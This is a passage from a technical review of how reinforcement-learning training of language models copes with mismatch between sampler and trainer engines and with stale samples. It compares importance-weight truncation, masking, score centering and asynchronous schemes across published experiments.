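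The result fits a prediction by Zhao and colleagues that benchmark scores under truncation may stop improving as training continues. Their evidence from the trillion-parameter Ring-1T is less relevant here because they did not test truncation at that scale. Uncorrected GRPO made the model's gradients and the gap between the engines grow rapidly, and IcePop largely stopped this.

Yu and colleagues provide a more independent test, since their own method is neither IcePop nor a fixed cap. They trained each model for 87 steps, going through the 7,473 GSM8K training problems three times with four responses per problem, so every method learned from about 90,000 responses. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

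| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
| No correction | 30.99 ± 0.22 | 35.83 ± 1.08 | 68.26 ± 0.27 |
| Exact token weights | 32.48 ± 1.21 | 35.47 ± 0.34 | 68.72 ± 0.30 |
| Token ratio capped at 2 | 31.40 ± 2.47 | 36.02 ± 0.51 | 69.14 ± 0.30 |
| IcePop, 0.5 to 5 | 34.18 ± 0.55 | 36.73 ± 0.73 | 68.99 ± 0.51 |
| Response product capped at 2 | 32.28 ± 0.86 | 35.95 ± 0.20 | 68.99 ± 0.61 |
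| Response product masked outside 0.5 to 2 | 31.15 ± 0.67 | 36.10 ± 0.71 | 68.68 ± 0.15 |
| CIS | 34.78 ± 0.25 | 37.16 ± 0.73 | 69.88 ± 0.55 |

IcePop scored 2.8 points higher than truncation on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, but with three seeds per method, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +8.5 points. IcePop led by 0.7 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and truncation led by 0.15 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, both within the variation between seeds.

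Most of the uncertainty on Qwen1.5-MoE comes from truncation, whose accuracy on the GSM8K test problems had a standard deviation of 5.1 points across seeds, compared with 1.0 for IcePop. On 5,489 knowledge and programming questions unrelated to the training data, the same IcePop models scored 56.6% with almost no variation. The truncation models scored 53.9%, barely above the untrained model's 53.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On the other two models, truncation's average varied less than IcePop's.

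Truncation and IcePop did about equally well on the training task, with average rewards of 0.861 and 0.859 in the last pass through the data. Their performance differed only under the test conditions, possibly because truncation made the model's choices more predictable, with an entropy of 0.064 compared with 0.113 under IcePop. But low entropy alone cannot be the cause, because CIS had an entropy of only 0.071 and the best accuracy.

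Correcting whole responses did not help much. On Qwen1.5-MoE, capping the product of a response's token ratios scored slightly higher than capping each token's ratio, but lower than IcePop. Masking whole responses did no better than the token cap. Both response-level methods also had lower training reward, 0.803 with the cap and 0.759 with the mask, which rejected 95% of responses.

The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B are of little use for ranking the methods. That model solved 95% of the GSM8K test problems before training, so it had little left to learn, and all the methods in the table scored within 1.7 points of each other. GSPO, which does not correct the mismatch, scored 69.23 on this model, above both IcePop and truncation. On Qwen1.5-MoE, GSPO scored 28.90, no better than the untrained model.

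### Quantized samplers and artificial noise

Marek and Ryabinin tested larger mismatches. Because published methods often combine a correction with other changes, Marek and Ryabinin applied every correction to the same basic objective, REINFORCE with group-centered rewards and one update per batch. They used the same limits as Yu and colleagues, a cap of 2 for truncation and IcePop's range of 0.5 to 5 for masking.

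They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base for up to 800 steps with three increasingly coarse samplers:

| Sampler | No correction | Token mask | Token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating-point | 58% | about the same | about the same |
| Same, with a 4-bit floating-point cache | collapsed within 200 steps | collapsed late in training | stable, 51% |
| 8-bit integer, with a 4-bit integer cache | below 5% | below 5% | 12% |

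The percentages are the accuracy of the responses the sampler generated during training. Coarser quantization can make the sampler worse at mathematics, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. In the first row, every method had one seed. With the 4-bit floating-point cache, truncation had four seeds and masking had three. With the integer cache, both had three. Uncorrected training had one seed in every row because the researchers repeated only the methods that looked best at first.

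This is the clearest case in which truncation beat masking. The drift formulas suggest this is because quantization errors are persistent, and dropping a token leaves more of the error uncorrected than capping its ratio does. As the sampler gets coarser, more tokens should fall outside the mask's range, and the choice of rule should matter more. This explanation is an inference, since the published curves show accuracy rather than drift.

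Truncation also has limits. It reached only 12%, and the model lost most of its ability to learn from the task. Score centering, an unweighted correction, reached 30% with the same sampler.

In tests with Qwen3-0.6B and artificial noise in the sampler's weights, truncation was stable at the lowest of three noise levels but collapsed at about step 180 at the middle level and step 40 at the highest. Masking was also among the better methods overall, but it too was unstable at the highest level when used alone.

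DPPO, the mask that limits how much probability can move, did worse than truncation at every noise level. But in the stability test by Qi, Zhou and colleagues, which used a model with ordinary engine differences, DPPO was stable and truncated weights without a mask collapsed. PPO's and DAPO's clips also failed under weight noise and under an 8-bit integer sampler.

Zheng and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, tested whether a long run with a quantized sampler needs importance weights. They trained a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 4,096 mathematics problems, with an 8-bit sampler and a BF16 trainer. Each update used 1,024 responses of up to 32,768 tokens. They measured accuracy on 90 competition problems, with 32 answers to each.

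With one update per batch and token weights capped at 5, training was stable and reached the best accuracy. Without the weights, training soon collapsed and entropy fell sharply. Making the trainer reuse the sampler's expert choices reduced the KL divergence between the engines but did not prevent this collapse. With the weights, reusing the expert choices did not improve accuracy.

The researchers also tried dividing each response's contribution by its length, as GRPO does. Training remained stable but accuracy was lower. They explain that this division changes the objective, so the update no longer approximates the gradient of the average reward.

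These experiments are strong evidence for correcting the mismatch in long runs with 8-bit samplers. They do not compare truncation with masking, and Zheng and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

### Remedies compared with a run that has no mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* shows how close each of four remedies comes to training without a mismatch, while most comparisons show only which of two imperfect methods does better. The researchers trained the dense model Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using vLLM and these remedies, and compared the rewards with those of the mismatch-free VeXact run.

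Two of the remedies only rejected whole responses, using the K3 score. One computed the score from the mismatch ratio $k = p_{\text{old}}/q$, and the other from the total ratio $p_\theta/q$, which also includes how much the policy has changed since it generated the response. The other two remedies capped token ratios at 2 and also rejected responses using a score computed from their mismatch ratios, K1 in one and K3 in the other.

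Rejecting samples based on the mismatch ratio led to higher reward than rejecting them based on the total ratio. Combining token truncation with response rejection worked best and stayed close to the VeXact run. K1 and K3 gave similar results.

The total ratio is a worse test because it multiplies $k$ by the update ratio $\rho$, so it can discard responses because the model has learned and keep others that are mismatched. If the two engines agree on a token ($k = 1$) and an earlier update has raised its probability by 25% ($\rho = 1.25$), the total ratio is 1.25, and the token counts toward rejection even though the engines agree. If $k = 0.8$ and $\rho = 1.25$, the total ratio is 1, and the token looks matched even though the engines disagree by 20%.

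In this experiment, the two tests differ only after the first of the four updates on each batch, because $\rho$ is 1 until then. The researchers argue that PPO's clip already limits how far the policy moves, so rejecting on the total ratio partly duplicates the clip, while rejecting on the mismatch ratio checks whether the trainer's starting distribution is close enough to the one that produced the response.

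The benefit of adding truncation is harder to interpret, because the combined remedies also changed the clip. With rejection alone, the objective for an accepted response was

$$\sum_t \min\left(\frac{p_\theta}{q}A,\ \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{p_\theta}{q},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon\Big)A\right)$$

With truncation added, it became

$$\sum_t \min(k_t,\,2)\,\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)A\big)$$

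In the first version, the mismatch itself can trigger the clip. In the second, only changes in the policy can trigger it, and the mismatch affects only the token's weight. The improvement could come from this change, from the cap or from both.

The VeXact paper includes no run with truncation alone or with a token mask like IcePop. It therefore shows that the combination works in this setting, but not that response rejection is necessary or that truncation is better than masking. The remedy runs also used only one seed. The extra seeds mentioned earlier were for comparing VeXact with uncorrected vLLM runs.

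The published rejection formula sums K3 over the response and rejects any response whose total exceeds 0.001. A single token with a log-probability gap of 0.045 would exceed that limit, so almost every long response would be rejected. The limit makes more sense for an average over tokens, which is how verl's documentation uses it. A team that copies the number should check whether its software computes the sum or the average.

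With only an upper limit, K1 rejects responses that are less probable under the trainer than under the sampler but accepts those that are more probable. K1 and K3 may still have produced similar results because the mismatch K1 catches is the more common kind, as explained earlier, and token truncation limits the large ratios that K1 misses.

### Why the rankings differ

The size of the mismatch explains much of the disagreement. Uncorrected training and the best corrections performed alike when the mismatch was small, as in Marek and Ryabinin's run with an 8-bit sampler, and almost every method failed when it was large enough. A study can rank the methods only between these extremes, so Marek and Ryabinin enlarged the mismatch in their short runs.

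The number of bits in the sampler poorly predicts how serious the problem will be. Marek and Ryabinin's uncorrected run with an 8-bit sampler remained stable for 800 steps, while Zheng and colleagues' run with the same base model and an 8-bit sampler collapsed quickly. Zheng and colleagues allowed responses 32 times as long, which may explain the difference, since Zhao and colleagues found wider gaps at later positions in a response. But the two 8-bit runs also differed in training data, batch size and starting checkpoint, and no experiment changed only the length.

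Mixture-of-experts models usually have larger mismatches than dense ones. Their routing errors may be less persistent than quantization errors, so dropping the affected tokens may do less harm. This could explain why IcePop did well with ordinary mixture-of-experts mismatch but failed sooner than truncation did with a 4-bit cache.

This remains a hypothesis because no study compared the two rules on errors of equal size but different persistence. No study covered here directly compares token masking with truncation on a dense model with ordinary mismatch, either. Yu and colleagues expect the choice to matter less for dense models, but they did not train any.

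Which approach trains better can depend on how long the run lasts. In Marek and Ryabinin's test with the 4-bit floating-point cache, masking worked for much of the run but collapsed late. Yu and colleagues stopped after 87 steps, so they could have missed such a failure. Zheng and colleagues also cite run length in disagreeing with Ma and colleagues, who had reported that reusing the sampler's expert choices outperformed truncation. Ma and colleagues' runs lasted at most 180 steps and used a BF16 sampler, so the mismatch was milder and had less time to cause damage.

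Thresholds can matter more than the choice between masking and truncation. In Yu and colleagues' study, IcePop and truncation differed by 2.8 points on Qwen1.5-MoE, while reducing the truncation cap from 2 to 1.13 lowered the score by 22.5 points. Most of these comparisons used default settings, often chosen for smaller mismatches. Marek and Ryabinin did not tune IcePop's range for their coarsest samplers, so IcePop might have lasted longer with a wider range. Zheng and colleagues used a truncation cap of 5 where the other studies used 2, so even the truncation results are hard to compare.

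Finally, the same name can refer to different training procedures. The Ling Team tested a version of IcePop that also includes PPO's clip and divides each response's contribution by its length. Marek and Ryabinin removed the clip and divided by the total number of tokens in the batch. Zheng and colleagues' result shows that dividing by length can lower accuracy even when the importance weights stay the same.

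The optimizer may also affect the ranking. Marek and Ryabinin used stochastic gradient descent, in which a token with a very large weight causes a proportionally large step. Many teams use Adam or a variant, which rescales updates by the size of recent gradients and so reduces such steps. In Marek and Ryabinin's experience, the two optimizers performed about equally well, but the corrections might still rank differently under each.

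### Accuracy, collapse and learning speed

Yu and colleagues provide the best documentation of final accuracy on new problems. They fixed the number of responses, repeated each run three times and tested the final model instead of choosing the best checkpoint. Their results favor IcePop over truncation on one model, with considerable uncertainty, and show no clear difference on the other two. The Ling Team also measured accuracy on new problems and found a larger advantage for IcePop, but did not repeat its runs.

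Marek and Ryabinin's 30B results, which cover accuracy on training problems and time to collapse, favor truncation when the mismatch is severe. With the 4-bit floating-point cache, training collapsed with masking but not with truncation. However, a stable run isn't necessarily accurate, and truncation's 51% accuracy on training problems doesn't measure how well the trained model would solve new problems with a more precise inference engine.

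None of the five studies reports how many responses each method had to generate to reach a chosen accuracy. That number would show whether discarding masked tokens slows learning, and most teams could use it to calculate cost directly. The closest substitute is the training reward in Yu and colleagues' last pass, since all their methods had used the same number of responses by then. Truncation and IcePop had almost equal rewards, which suggests that masking 3.6% of tokens did not noticeably slow IcePop's learning. Capping or masking whole responses was slower, but all methods used the same learning rate, and a different one might have suited these two approaches better.

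The evidence is limited partly because these experiments take so much compute. Marek and Ryabinin needed about 3,750 GPU-hours for 47 runs of the 30B model, even with responses limited to 1,024 tokens. Zheng and colleagues estimate that each update takes 5 to 6 GPU-hours with much longer responses. At that rate, a single run of 1,000 updates would take 5,000 to 6,000 GPU-hours, and comparing two methods with three seeds each would take at least 30,000.

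## Does the answer change when samples are outdated?

The answer does change, because the gap between the sampler and the trainer grows with every update. This makes importance weights more necessary but causes them to fail sooner. Teams can also remove the staleness by copying the trainer's current parameters to the sampler, though this doesn't fix engine errors.

### What waiting for fresh samples costs

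A synchronous system generates a batch, trains on it and then updates the sampler, so it can't start training until the longest response is finished. The slides for *AReaL*, an asynchronous training system, describe a batch in which most responses take 10 minutes and one takes 2 hours. Processors that handle only short responses are idle for 110 of the 120 minutes. Agent tasks are often this slow. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) mentions a coding benchmark where generating even a small batch can take more than 100 minutes.

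Extra processors help less than one might expect. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, found that one H100 running a 7B model generates text almost in proportion to its batch size, up to about 128 responses. Splitting a fixed batch across more processors therefore leaves each one underused. They express the speed of learning as a product:

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\Delta t} = \frac{\Delta R}{\Delta S} \times \frac{\Delta S}{\Delta t}$$

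Here $R$ is the average reward, $S$ is the number of samples processed and $t$ is time. Asynchronous training processes more samples per hour, but each stale sample raises the reward less than a fresh one would. Using stale samples is worthwhile as long as the product of reward gained per sample and samples processed per hour rises.

### Why the lag grows and the engine error does not

Li, Zhou and Lan split the error in a sampled token's log-probability into two parts:

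$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{q} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

These are the logarithms of the update ratio $\rho$ and the mismatch ratio $k$, so the split is exact. Measuring the two parts takes one extra pass through the trainer with the sampler's weights.

The numerical discrepancy depends on the engines and the sampler's weights, so it stays the same for a given token until the next synchronization. The policy lag is approximately $\Delta^\top s_t$, where $\Delta$ is the total change in the trainer's weights since the last synchronization and $s_t$ is the token's score, so every update can increase it. With a stale sampler, the lag summed over a response grew by about 0.7 per step. By about step 12, it had reached 8.9, the constant total that an 8-bit sampler produced on long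 responses.

Training on outdated samples can also widen the gap between the sampler and the trainer. Suppose the sampler gives a wrong token a probability of 0.2, and earlier updates have lowered the trainer's probability to 0.02. The sampler still produces the token at the old rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving the token a weight of 0.1. Score centering removes the drift but leaves the weight at 1, so the token has about ten times the influence it should. The oversized update moves the trainer's parameters further, which makes the next gap larger.

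In symbols, if $g_n$ is the correct gradient at step $n$, $b_n$ the remaining bias and $\eta$ the learning rate, then

$$\Delta_{n+1} = \Delta_n + \eta(g_n + b_n) \approx (I - \eta M)\Delta_n + \eta g_n$$

The accumulated change $\Delta_n$ produces a bias $b_n \approx -M\Delta_n$, where $M$ is a matrix. Along an eigenvector of $M$ with a negative eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the change accumulated so far by $1 + \eta|\lambda|$. Synchronization resets $\Delta$ to zero.

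Li and colleagues found signs of this loop in Qwen3-0.6B. After 20 steps of score centering, the average lag was −0.66 for tokens with negative advantages and −0.37 for tokens with positive ones. Under importance sampling, the two groups had similar lags. When they plotted weight change against learning rate times steps, halving the learning rate did not change the curve. The extra weight change under score centering also grew faster than linearly, which would be expected from a feedback loop but not from a constant bias.

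A sample's age in updates is therefore of little use without the learning rate. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) likewise finds that the boundary between stable and unstable training lies at a constant product of learning rate and synchronization interval. Its runs with different random seeds all collapsed on the same batch of responses, which suggests a systematic error more than bad luck.

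### Corrections with a stale sampler

Li and colleagues compared corrections by training Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown three times with each one, for 40 steps per run. The stale sampler kept its initial weights throughout. The table gives accuracy on 64 test problems, with eight answers per problem. The model scored 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training with a fresh BF16 sampler.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler | Both |
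|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling, cap of 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Importance sampling with centering | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

With the 8-bit sampler, importance sampling, score centering and their combination are hard to tell apart. Measured by KL divergence, each left the model about as close to a run with a fresh sampler as two such runs were to each other. With the stale sampler, the differences are much larger, and the combination clearly beats either method alone. Each method alone scored higher when the stale sampler was also quantized. Quantization is unlikely to have helped, so differences of several points between columns may be noise.

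Marek and Ryabinin ran a similar test on the same model, with three seeds and a sampler that received new weights every 64 steps. Score centering did best when they combined it with importance weights, either capped by truncation or masked as in IcePop. They explain that centering removes drift but still judges which tokens lead to reward based on the sampler's choices, which importance weights partly correct. When samples are stale, adding importance weights to centering seems to matter more than whether they are capped or masked.

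PPO's and DAPO's clips also worked with this stale sampler, although they failed with an 8-bit integer one. Marek and Ryabinin note that the clip is meant to limit ratios caused by changes in the policy. If earlier updates have raised a good token's ratio to 1.3, the model has already learned from that token, and dropping it prevents an overshoot. If the ratio comes only from differences between the engines, the clip drops a token the model hasn't learned from.

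Clipping works on outdated samples only if its probability ratio reflects how much the model has changed since the sampler's version. Marek and Ryabinin's ratio does, because they divided by the probability the sampler recorded. In their PPO runs, Li and colleagues divided by the trainer's probability just before each batch, so the ratio started at 1 however old the sampler was. Those runs ended at 0% accuracy.

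### When to refresh the sampler

Importance weights stop working once the lag is large. On Qwen3-1.7B, the effective sample size of the lag ratios fell below half the batch at step 11. At the same step, the run with importance sampling began to diverge from training with a fresh sampler. By step 40, accuracy with importance sampling was 0.5%, compared with 33.4% before training.

Monitoring the average lag would not have revealed the drop in effective sample size early enough. If the lags were normally distributed with mean $\mu$, the effective sample size would be a fraction $e^{2\mu}$ of the batch and would fall to half the batch at $\mu = -0.35$. In the real run, it fell to half when the average lag was $-0.15$, three steps earlier than the formula predicted, because a few tokens had very large ratios.

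Li and colleagues' discrepancy-lag correction (DLC) treats the two parts of the error separately:

1. The sampler generates responses and records the probabilities of each sampled token and of the 128 most probable tokens at that position.
2. The trainer computes the same probabilities with the sampler's weights, which splits each error into lag and numerical discrepancy.
3. The update weights each token by its lag ratio $\rho_t$ and applies a clip, $m_t$. The clip drops tokens with positive advantages if the ratio exceeds 1.2, and tokens with negative advantages if it is below 0.8 or above 3.
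4. From each token's weighted score $u_t$, the update subtracts the average of $u_t$ over the sampler's possible choices at that position. This removes the drift from the numerical discrepancy:

$$\sum_t A_t\,\big(u_t - \mathbb{E}_q[u_t]\big), \qquad u_t = m_t\,\rho_t\,s_t$$

5. If the effective sample size of the lag ratios is below half the batch, the system copies the trainer's weights to the sampler.

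The last step is needed because reweighting can only change the influence of text that the sampler has written. If the trainer starts to favor text that the old sampler almost never produces, reweighting won't reveal the problem. Without refreshing, two of three DLC runs on Qwen3-1.7B fell below their starting accuracy and gave answers of about 26 tokens, while the KL divergence on the sampler's text still looked normal. In the trainer's text, about 90% of the divergence came from tokens that the initial model gave a probability below 0.001.

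With refreshing, all three runs stayed above their starting accuracy, and each needed only one refresh in 40 steps. The next table compares accuracy in three settings. The first column averages three runs, and the other two each show one run. In the last column, the sampler received new weights after every step, and its samples were at most four versions old.

| Correction | 1.7B, stale | 8B, stale | 1.7B, up to four versions old |
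|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sampler | 57.6% | 55.3% | 56.8% |
| Importance sampling | 0.5% | 51.0% | 52.9% |
| Importance sampling with refreshing | 36.6% | 50.4% | – |
| Importance sampling with centering | – | 51.8% | – |
| DLC | 51.9% | 49.6% | 55.9% |

The case for DLC over simpler combinations is weak. On the 0.6B model with a stale sampler, DLC scored 31.7% and importance sampling with centering scored 32.0%. DLC also scored slightly lower than that combination on the 8B model. It had a large advantage only on the 1.7B model, where the researchers did not test the combination. The evidence for refreshing is stronger. On the 1.7B model, refreshing kept most runs of both DLC and importance sampling from collapsing, although one importance-sampling run collapsed despite it.

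These experiments also do not show that staleness saves time. On the 1.7B model, a DLC step with a stale sampler took 113 seconds, while a step of training with a fresh sampler took 50. Most of the difference came from the extra trainer pass, about a third of which was avoidable. There was little waiting to eliminate because responses had at most 377 tokens, and copying the weights took about a second.

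### Limits on age

A system can also limit how old samples may become. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, do this before generation starts. If $N$ is the number of responses requested so far, $B$ the batch size, $i$ the trainer's current version and $a$ the maximum age, the system accepts a new request only if

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N-1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + a$$

The left side is the training step that will use the response if the system processes responses in order. With a batch size of 512, a maximum age of 4 and the trainer at version 10, the system can have requested at most 7,680 responses. It delays further requests instead of discarding finished responses.

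AReaL interrupts unfinished responses when new weights arrive, then continues them with those weights. This raised generation throughput by 12% to 17%, but it means a response can contain tokens from different model versions. Token ratios can handle this if the system records each token's probability during generation. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids mixed responses by letting each generation worker finish its current mini-batch before loading new weights.

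The training objective determines how much age is tolerable. AReaL uses Decoupled PPO, the importance-weighted form of the clipped objective described earlier. It centers the clip on the trainer's weights just before each training step, so the importance weight carries the lag that Li and colleagues' PPO runs left out. Clipping around the sampler's old policy would instead hold the trainer close to an outdated, weaker model. Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model with both versions and measured accuracy on AIME 2024:

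| Maximum age, in training steps | Ordinary PPO | Decoupled PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0% | – |
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| No limit | 34.0% | 36.9% |

With Decoupled PPO, limiting sample age to 8 or less lowered the score by at most one point, while removing the limit lowered it by five. Each setting was run only once, which may explain why ordinary PPO did worse with a limit of 4 than with a limit of 8.

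AReaL's full comparisons show how much time tolerating outdated samples can save. They used a maximum sample age of 8 for mathematics and 4 for programming, and the synchronous runs used a version of the same software.

| Model and test | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 42.0% in 41.0 hours | 42.2% in 14.8 hours |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 63.0% in 57.7 hours | 63.1% in 25.4 hours |
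| 14B, LiveCodeBench | 56.7% in 48.8 hours | 58.1% in 21.9 hours |
| 32B, LiveCodeBench | 61.2% in 51.1 hours | 61.0% in 31.1 hours |

PipelineRL has no such admission rule. It sends new weights to the sampler after every update, in the middle of responses, so the maximum age depends on how the team divides its processors:

$$g_{\max} = \left\lceil \frac{t_{\text{gen}}}{t_{\text{train}}} \right\rceil$$

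If the longest response takes 40 minutes to generate and each update takes 5 minutes, the response's first tokens are up to 8 versions old when training uses them, while its last tokens are nearly current.

Maximum age can make a batch look more outdated than it is. In Piché and colleagues' experiment with PipelineRL on a 7B model, some tokens were more than 50,000 samples behind the trainer, or about 49 updates. Yet the effective sample size was similar to that of a conventional run that made 8 updates per round of generation. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional run with 32 updates per round, the highest stable setting, though the researchers partly estimated the conventional run's speed.

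Some systems discard finished samples by age. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* accepts a response only if it is at most a chosen number of versions old, and finds that a looser limit slows early learning. Models trained with this limit did better on six mathematics benchmarks than models trained asynchronously without a filter, and training kept the time advantage of the asynchronous approach. But an age filter treats a harmless old response and a badly mismatched one alike. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead use the size of the log-ratio to identify the most mismatched tokens in each batch, and narrow PPO's clip range for those tokens.

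### Learning from very old samples

Zheng, Zhao and Chen argue that old samples remain useful but that the usual clip keeps training from making full use of them. They stored each response and trained on it once, at least 256 updates later. Ordinary GRPO learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy than it did with fresh samples. Without the clip, training went much better at first, sometimes matching the results with fresh samples, but then collapsed. In 90 million tokens from one such run, tokens whose ratios were further from 1 had higher entropy, so the clip mostly removed tokens where the model was uncertain.

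Their method, M2PO, limits the average squared log-ratio over the batch:

$$M_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\right)^2$$

M2PO considers only tokens that PPO could clip, meaning those with a positive advantage and a ratio above 1, or a negative advantage and a ratio below 1. If $M_2$, the average squared log-ratio of these tokens, exceeds 0.04, M2PO drops the token with the largest squared log-ratio and recalculates, repeating until $M_2$ no longer exceeds 0.04. If every such token had a ratio of 1.21, $M_2$ would be 0.036 and M2PO would keep them all, while PPO's clip at 1.2 would drop them all.

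Limiting $M_2$ also limits the variance of the ratios. If all ratios lie between $1/R$ and $R$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[(p_\theta/q - 1)^2\big] \le R^2 M_2$$

The guarantee is loose when $R$ is large. With $R = 10$ and $M_2 = 0.04$, the variance could be as high as 4. The guarantee also does not cover the tokens that M2PO exempts, such as those with a negative advantage and a very large ratio.

M2PO reduced the share of dropped tokens from 1.22% to 0.06% and matched the accuracy of training with fresh samples. The tests covered six model sizes from 1.7B to 32B. This is strong evidence that age alone does not make a sample useless.

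Other teams' results are less favorable to M2PO. In Li and colleagues' single runs, it scored 0% on the 8B model with a stale sampler and 23.8% on the 1.7B model with samples at most four versions old. These runs used a different task and optimizer, and 256 small updates may move a model less than 40 large ones. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports a method that beat M2PO by 1.4 points on Qwen3-8B-Base.

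*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) also finds that old samples contain a useful signal. Widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored fast early learning, but training later collapsed. The paper attributes the collapse to tokens with negative advantages and low ratios, and to the text that follows them. Such tokens are mistakes the model has already learned to avoid, and the same kind of token drives the feedback loop described by Li and colleagues. DeepSeek's rule of dropping only wrong answers that have become improbable is consistent with this finding, although it drops whole responses rather than individual tokens.

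### Taking smaller steps

A team can also keep the samples and learn less from each unreliable batch. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with samples up to 10 updates old. It weighted whole responses and capped the weights at 8, which delayed collapse longer than any other cap or mask it tested. The effective sample size still collapsed, after which the KL divergence between sampler and trainer rose sharply and accuracy fell.

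Their method, VCPO, scales the learning rate by the effective sample size. A common rule for the Adam optimizer increases the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. VCPO applies the rule to the effective size:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{f_{\text{stale}}}{f_{\text{fresh}}}}$$

Here $f$ is the effective sample size as a fraction of the batch, and the denominator is measured on a step with fresh samples. If $f$ falls from 0.9 to 0.225, the learning rate halves.

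VCPO also replaces the average reward that GRPO subtracts. For response $i$ with weight $w_i$, reward $R_i$ and gradient $g_i$, it subtracts

$$b^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2 R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2}$$

This value minimizes the sum of $w_i^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2(R_i-b)^2$, so the responses that could add the most noise have the most influence on the baseline.

On a long task with tools, VCPO used samples up to two updates old and matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105. Training collapsed in the run that only truncated response weights. On shorter tasks, VCPO also remained stable with samples up to 128 updates old.

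VCPO did less well in Li and colleagues' test on the 8B model, with 42.6% accuracy compared with 51.0% for token-level importance sampling. The sampler in that test never received new weights. Smaller steps slow the growth of the lag between the sampler and the model being trained, but only updating the sampler's weights can remove lag that has already built up. Huang and colleagues tested VCPO in a system that keeps sending new weights to the sampler, where smaller steps also mean each new sample starts with a smaller lag.

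## Can the choice be avoided by removing the mismatch or its bias?

A team can avoid much, but not all, of the choice between dropping and reweighting samples. If the engines match closely enough, the choice of correction hardly matters. Score centering cancels drift while keeping every token at full weight. Neither approach fully deals with staleness. Sampler Replay, a newer alternative, usually needs a weighting rule that drops some tokens.

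### Making both engines do the same arithmetic

The most direct fix is to make both engines add the same numbers in the same order. A batch-invariant kernel divides the work the same way for every batch size, so a response's probabilities don't depend on what else the server is processing. VeXact combines such kernels with the trainer's own model code and turns off an optimization that splits the attention calculation into pieces.

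This removes the mismatch completely but slows generation, because a kernel with a fixed layout cannot adapt to each batch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* describes VeXact's throughput as reasonable for practical training and points to newer batch-invariant kernels that lose less speed. Marek and Ryabinin, however, consider eliminating the mismatch impractical, because the kernels take extensive engineering and use the processors less efficiently. vLLM's open-source demonstration of bitwise-identical training used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters.

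### Matching the number format

Switching both engines from BF16 to FP16, which rounds eight times more finely, takes a few lines of code. Qi and colleagues found the switch made the log-ratio of a whole response about 24 times smaller. With that reduction, a log-ratio of 2.4 would fall to 0.1, so two probabilities that differed by a factor of 11 would differ by a factor of 1.1.

Using FP16 did not slow training, but FP16 covers a much narrower range. Values above about 65,500 overflow, and very small gradients round to zero. Training software avoids this rounding by multiplying the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then dividing the gradients by it. Qi and colleagues caution that overflow may be harder to manage in extremely large models.

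With BF16 and the verl library, uncorrected GRPO peaked at 73% training accuracy on the 1,460-problem stability test described earlier for DPPO. Token-level truncation peaked at 82%, and both runs then collapsed. Masked importance sampling of whole responses remained stable but learned slowly, reaching 95%. With FP16, importance sampling without any cap or mask beat all of these, reaching 99%.

The differences between methods almost disappeared when the comparison was repeated with all of them in FP16. This is the best evidence that a small enough mismatch makes the choice of correction unimportant. Keeping the trainer in BF16 and running the sampler in 32 bits also stabilized training, but made generation nearly three times slower.

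Switching to FP16 doesn't help a team that wants an 8-bit sampler for speed, but that team can run the trainer in 8 bits too. LMSYS tested three trainers on Qwen3-4B. One ran fully in 8 bits. The other two stayed in BF16 but rounded their inputs to 8 bits, either in the forward pass alone or in both passes. All three produced similar reductions in the share of tokens that exceeded the truncation cap, so matching the forward pass matters most. Full 8-bit training also narrowed the log-probability gap in mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 235 billion parameters.

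8-bit arithmetic is theoretically twice as fast as BF16, but converting between formats can make training slower than BF16 when batches are small. Extra copies of the weights also use up some of the expected memory savings, and the trainer's own calculations become less precise. Matching the formats removes the gap caused by quantization, but differences between the engines' kernels can remain.

### Replaying the sampler's expert choices

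For mixture-of-experts models, Ma and colleagues record the sampler's expert choices and make the trainer use them, a method called Rollout Routing Replay. The trainer still decides how much weight each chosen expert gets:

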